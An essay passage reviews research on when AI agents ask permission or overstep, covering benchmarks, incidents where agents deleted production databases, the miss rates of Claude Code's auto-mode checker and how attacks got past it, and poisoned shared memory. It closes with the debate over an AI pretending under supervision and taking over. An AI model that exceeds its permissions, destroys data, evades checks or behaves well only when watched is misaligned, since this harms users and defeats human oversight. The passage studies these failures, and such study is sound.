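The models again behaved differently when acting than when judging a proposed action. When they did 48 of the tasks with simulated tools, all ten asked the user less often than they had chosen to in their judgements. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5 per cent of its judgements, but ended only 4.2 per cent of the tasks with a question. The two set-ups differed in several ways, including whether the model saw a proposed action, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the change. When a written policy specified what to do, the three models Pochampally tested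 made the right decision at least 97 per cent of the time. Explicit rules therefore work well for the cases they cover, but the rule at PocketOS mentioned only git commands.

Sometimes an agent detects a problem too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and not the other. A model had to get both right, so one that always refused would score zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of the pairs right, and 13 of the 17 got fewer than half. When asked to cancel a flight and book a later one, some agents cancelled first, then found that no suitable seat was available and told the user that the rebooking had failed. They could have checked for a seat before cancelling, without risk. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping when they should.

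An agent's setup can matter as much as its model. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests that they could complete without touching anything else. In one, the user wants a folder tidied, and among the rubbish is an old file with the only copy of some passwords. Claude Code never overstepped when the request spelled out what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1 per cent of runs when Qu and colleagues removed only that passage.

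The same models overstepped at different rates in different agent programs. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs, compared with 5.4 to 27.7 per cent for three more permissive programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 per cent depending on the program. A related project, *SNARE* (2026), found overstepping in 19.5 per cent of 10,000 runs, but it deliberately repeated the scenarios that most often led to overstepping, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

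### Plaut's case for caution in unfamiliar situations

Benjamin Plaut, who helped prove the guarantees for agents that ask a mentor, sets out a broader programme in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. Plaut argues that many failures happen because a system meets situations unlike those in its training, which researchers call *distribution shift*. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on a clear table, and there is now a vase in the way. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase is good, bad or unimportant, and the robot could not work this out even if it were more intelligent.

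Plaut argues that training can't cover every situation and people can't watch every agent all the time, so agents should learn to notice when they are uncertain, ask for help, and do something safe until it arrives. This assumes that an agent wants to cooperate. Plaut accepts that an agent with harmful goals would probably hide its uncertainty, and sees the approach as part of training rather than a way to catch such an agent later.

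Noticing uncertainty is hard even in a simple video game. Plaut and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of each level and succeeded about 95 per cent of the time. When they moved the coin, the agent jumped past it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let it call for help. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. One of the two best methods gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at every step, so the longer a level took, the more likely the agent was to ask. This worked because running to the wall did no harm, but if the wall had been deadly, help would often have come too late.

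Language models already have some ability to recognise risky situations. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) added a paragraph to agents' instructions telling them to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. Plaut, who supervised the project, reports that across 12 models and 144 tasks, safety rose by an average of 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03, both on scales from 0 to 3.

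The new paragraph also reminded the agents to be careful, and this reminder, rather than the option to quit, may explain much of the gain. Tang and colleagues, who used the same set of simulated tasks, found that safety instructions alone raised Claude 3.5's pass rate from 18 to 55 per cent.

### Who should answer when an agent asks

Asking for approval helps only if whoever answers is paying attention. Claude Code used to ask its users to approve most commands, and they approved 97 per cent of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, they were asked to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it, while an automatic checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about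 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code. They might have been more careful with their own company's database, although Grigorev let a disastrous command through on a site he cared about. The proofs about mentors assume that the mentor's answers don't get worse as the questions add up, which isn't true of a person who gets tired.

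The automatic checker makes mistakes too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, but missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change) does not give permission to overwrite a project's history.

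If agents attempt a million actions a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, a checker that misses 17 per cent of the dangerous ones lets 17 through every day. A faster and stricter stage of the same checker missed 6.6 per cent but blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions, which would be about 85,000 a day. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### How one agent's lesson reaches the others

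Researchers first studied how artificial agents learn from one another in games. In 2023, Bhoopchand and colleagues trained agents in a simulated world to follow an expert that visited a series of goals in the right order, and to repeat the route after the expert had left. In 2024, Cook and colleagues had each generation of agents learn from the one before and explore on its own. The later generations did better than agents that had spent the same total time learning alone. Mistakes in these games only lowered an agent's score, so the agents could explore safely.

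Language-model agents can pass on lessons in words. *ReasoningBank*, a 2025 system by Ouyang and colleagues, has an agent write down what it learned from successes and failures and look up relevant notes before later tasks. The agent itself judges whether an attempt succeeded, so it can record a wrong lesson if it misjudges the result.

A failure like the one at PocketOS can reach other agents in several ways.

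| Route | Who gets the lesson | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | Agents that search the same store of notes | An agent may not find the note, or the note may be wrong |
| Written instructions | Every agent that receives them | A rule may not cover the next case |
| Incident records | Anyone who looks them up | The first report may be incomplete |
| Retraining | Every copy of the new model | It takes time and can change other behaviour |

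Railway now publishes written instructions for agents that explain how its service works, what to check before a change and which command to use for each task. These instructions can supply facts that are too recent for the model's training text, but they also need updating. Text from before May 2026 describes Railway's API deletions as immediate. Deletions are now delayed, so an agent relying on the old text would be more cautious than necessary. If a company removed such a delay, the old text would make agents dangerously confident.

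Incident records can preserve mistakes from early reporting along with the details of a failure. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), dated three days after the deletion, records that the agent deleted all the backups and caused significant data loss. It does not mention that Railway later recovered the data. Other reports get little notice. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a thread on Railway's support forum that has no replies, the user johanstivenrengifo wrote that an agent he had asked to look into a connection error had deleted a database and its disk.

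Software has a great advantage in that a lesson can be copied exactly to every agent. A Fijian mother has to teach each daughter which fish to avoid, and some daughters miss part of it, but a company can send a file to a million computers without losing any of it. There is also some evidence that safeguards improved using known cases can work on new ones. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, showed Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past its checker. Anthropic improved the checker, and Apollo then tested it with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught.

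Copying also gives agents the same blind spots. Suppose 1,000 companies each use an agent built on a different model, and each model has a 1 in 100 chance of mistaking a new deletion command for a harmless one. On average, ten companies lose their data, and the other 990 can learn from them. If all the companies use the same model, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them loses data and a 1 per cent chance that they all do. The average loss is still ten, but in the bad case every company may run the command before anyone can give a warning, like the band that shared a poisonous meal. In practice, copies of a model don't all behave alike. Qu and colleagues' results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show how much an agent's behaviour can depend on the program around the model, so companies can reduce the danger by varying the program and the checks as well as the model.

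A false lesson spreads as easily as a true one. If an agent restarts a server just before an unrelated failure and notes that restarting is dangerous, every agent that reads the note may stop restarting servers, and the rule can persist as a needless food taboo does. An attacker can also plant a false lesson. Agents sometimes follow instructions hidden in a web page or file, so a shared memory that stores such text could pass the attacker's instructions to every agent that uses it.

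Developers of AI agents can test a doubtful rule more safely than a village can test a taboo. They can copy a system, fill it with invented data and let an agent break the rule there. But the copy may leave out what makes the action dangerous, such as a token that works on the live system. A note that records the rule's source, date and reason also makes it easier to see when the rule no longer applies.

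### Errors that nobody survives

All these ways of spreading a lesson require someone to survive the first failure. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that people would have no second try if an AI system became able to overpower humanity and wanted something incompatible with human survival. Developers would have tested their safety methods only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, and those methods would have to work the first time under different conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe thoroughly on the ground, but many have still failed in space, where nobody could reach them to make repairs.

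An AI might behave well under supervision because it has no opportunity to do otherwise, or because it is pretending. The change from supervised to unsupervised is then a distribution shift in Plaut's sense, a new situation in which the good behaviour may not continue.

The usual reply is that weaker systems and smaller failures give usable warnings. Paul Christiano, who formerly led a team at OpenAI that worked on making AI systems do what people intend, made this point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 response to an earlier version of the argument. He wrote that having one critical try doesn't mean people can learn nothing from the experiments and failures before it. Agents that delete databases already show some of the faults that would matter in a more powerful system. They exceed their instructions, use access nobody meant to give them, and act before checking. Developers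 can study these faults and test remedies while the damage is limited.

Both sides can accept that earlier systems provide some evidence, but they disagree about how much of it will still apply to a system that could overpower people. Tests of current agents partly support each side. Pochampally's models asked much less often when acting than when judging, and Claude Code began to overstep when one passage was removed from its instructions. If changes this small can make a test misleading, the change to a far more powerful AI could too. But Anthropic's improved checker caught attacks it had never seen, although they were of the same general kind and came from the same testers.

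A better test would be to take a safety method developed on one generation of models, predict how well it will work on the next, and apply it unchanged. Repeated success would favour Christiano's view, and repeated surprises would favour Yudkowsky and Soares's. But even a good record would leave a lot of doubt. If the method had a 25 per cent chance of failing on each new generation, it would still have about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding ten times in a row (0.75^10). Those ten successes would also be a guide to the eleventh generation only if that generation differed from the tenth about as much as earlier generations differed from each other. So it also matters whether the evidence shows that abilities arrive gradually or in sudden jumps, and whether models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

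The reply also depends on people acting on the warnings they get. Replit's agent deleted a live database nine months before an agent deleted PocketOS's, and the Replit incident was widely reported. Railway already delayed deletions made in its dashboard, but it extended the delay to its API only after an agent had deleted a database belonging to one of its own customers.
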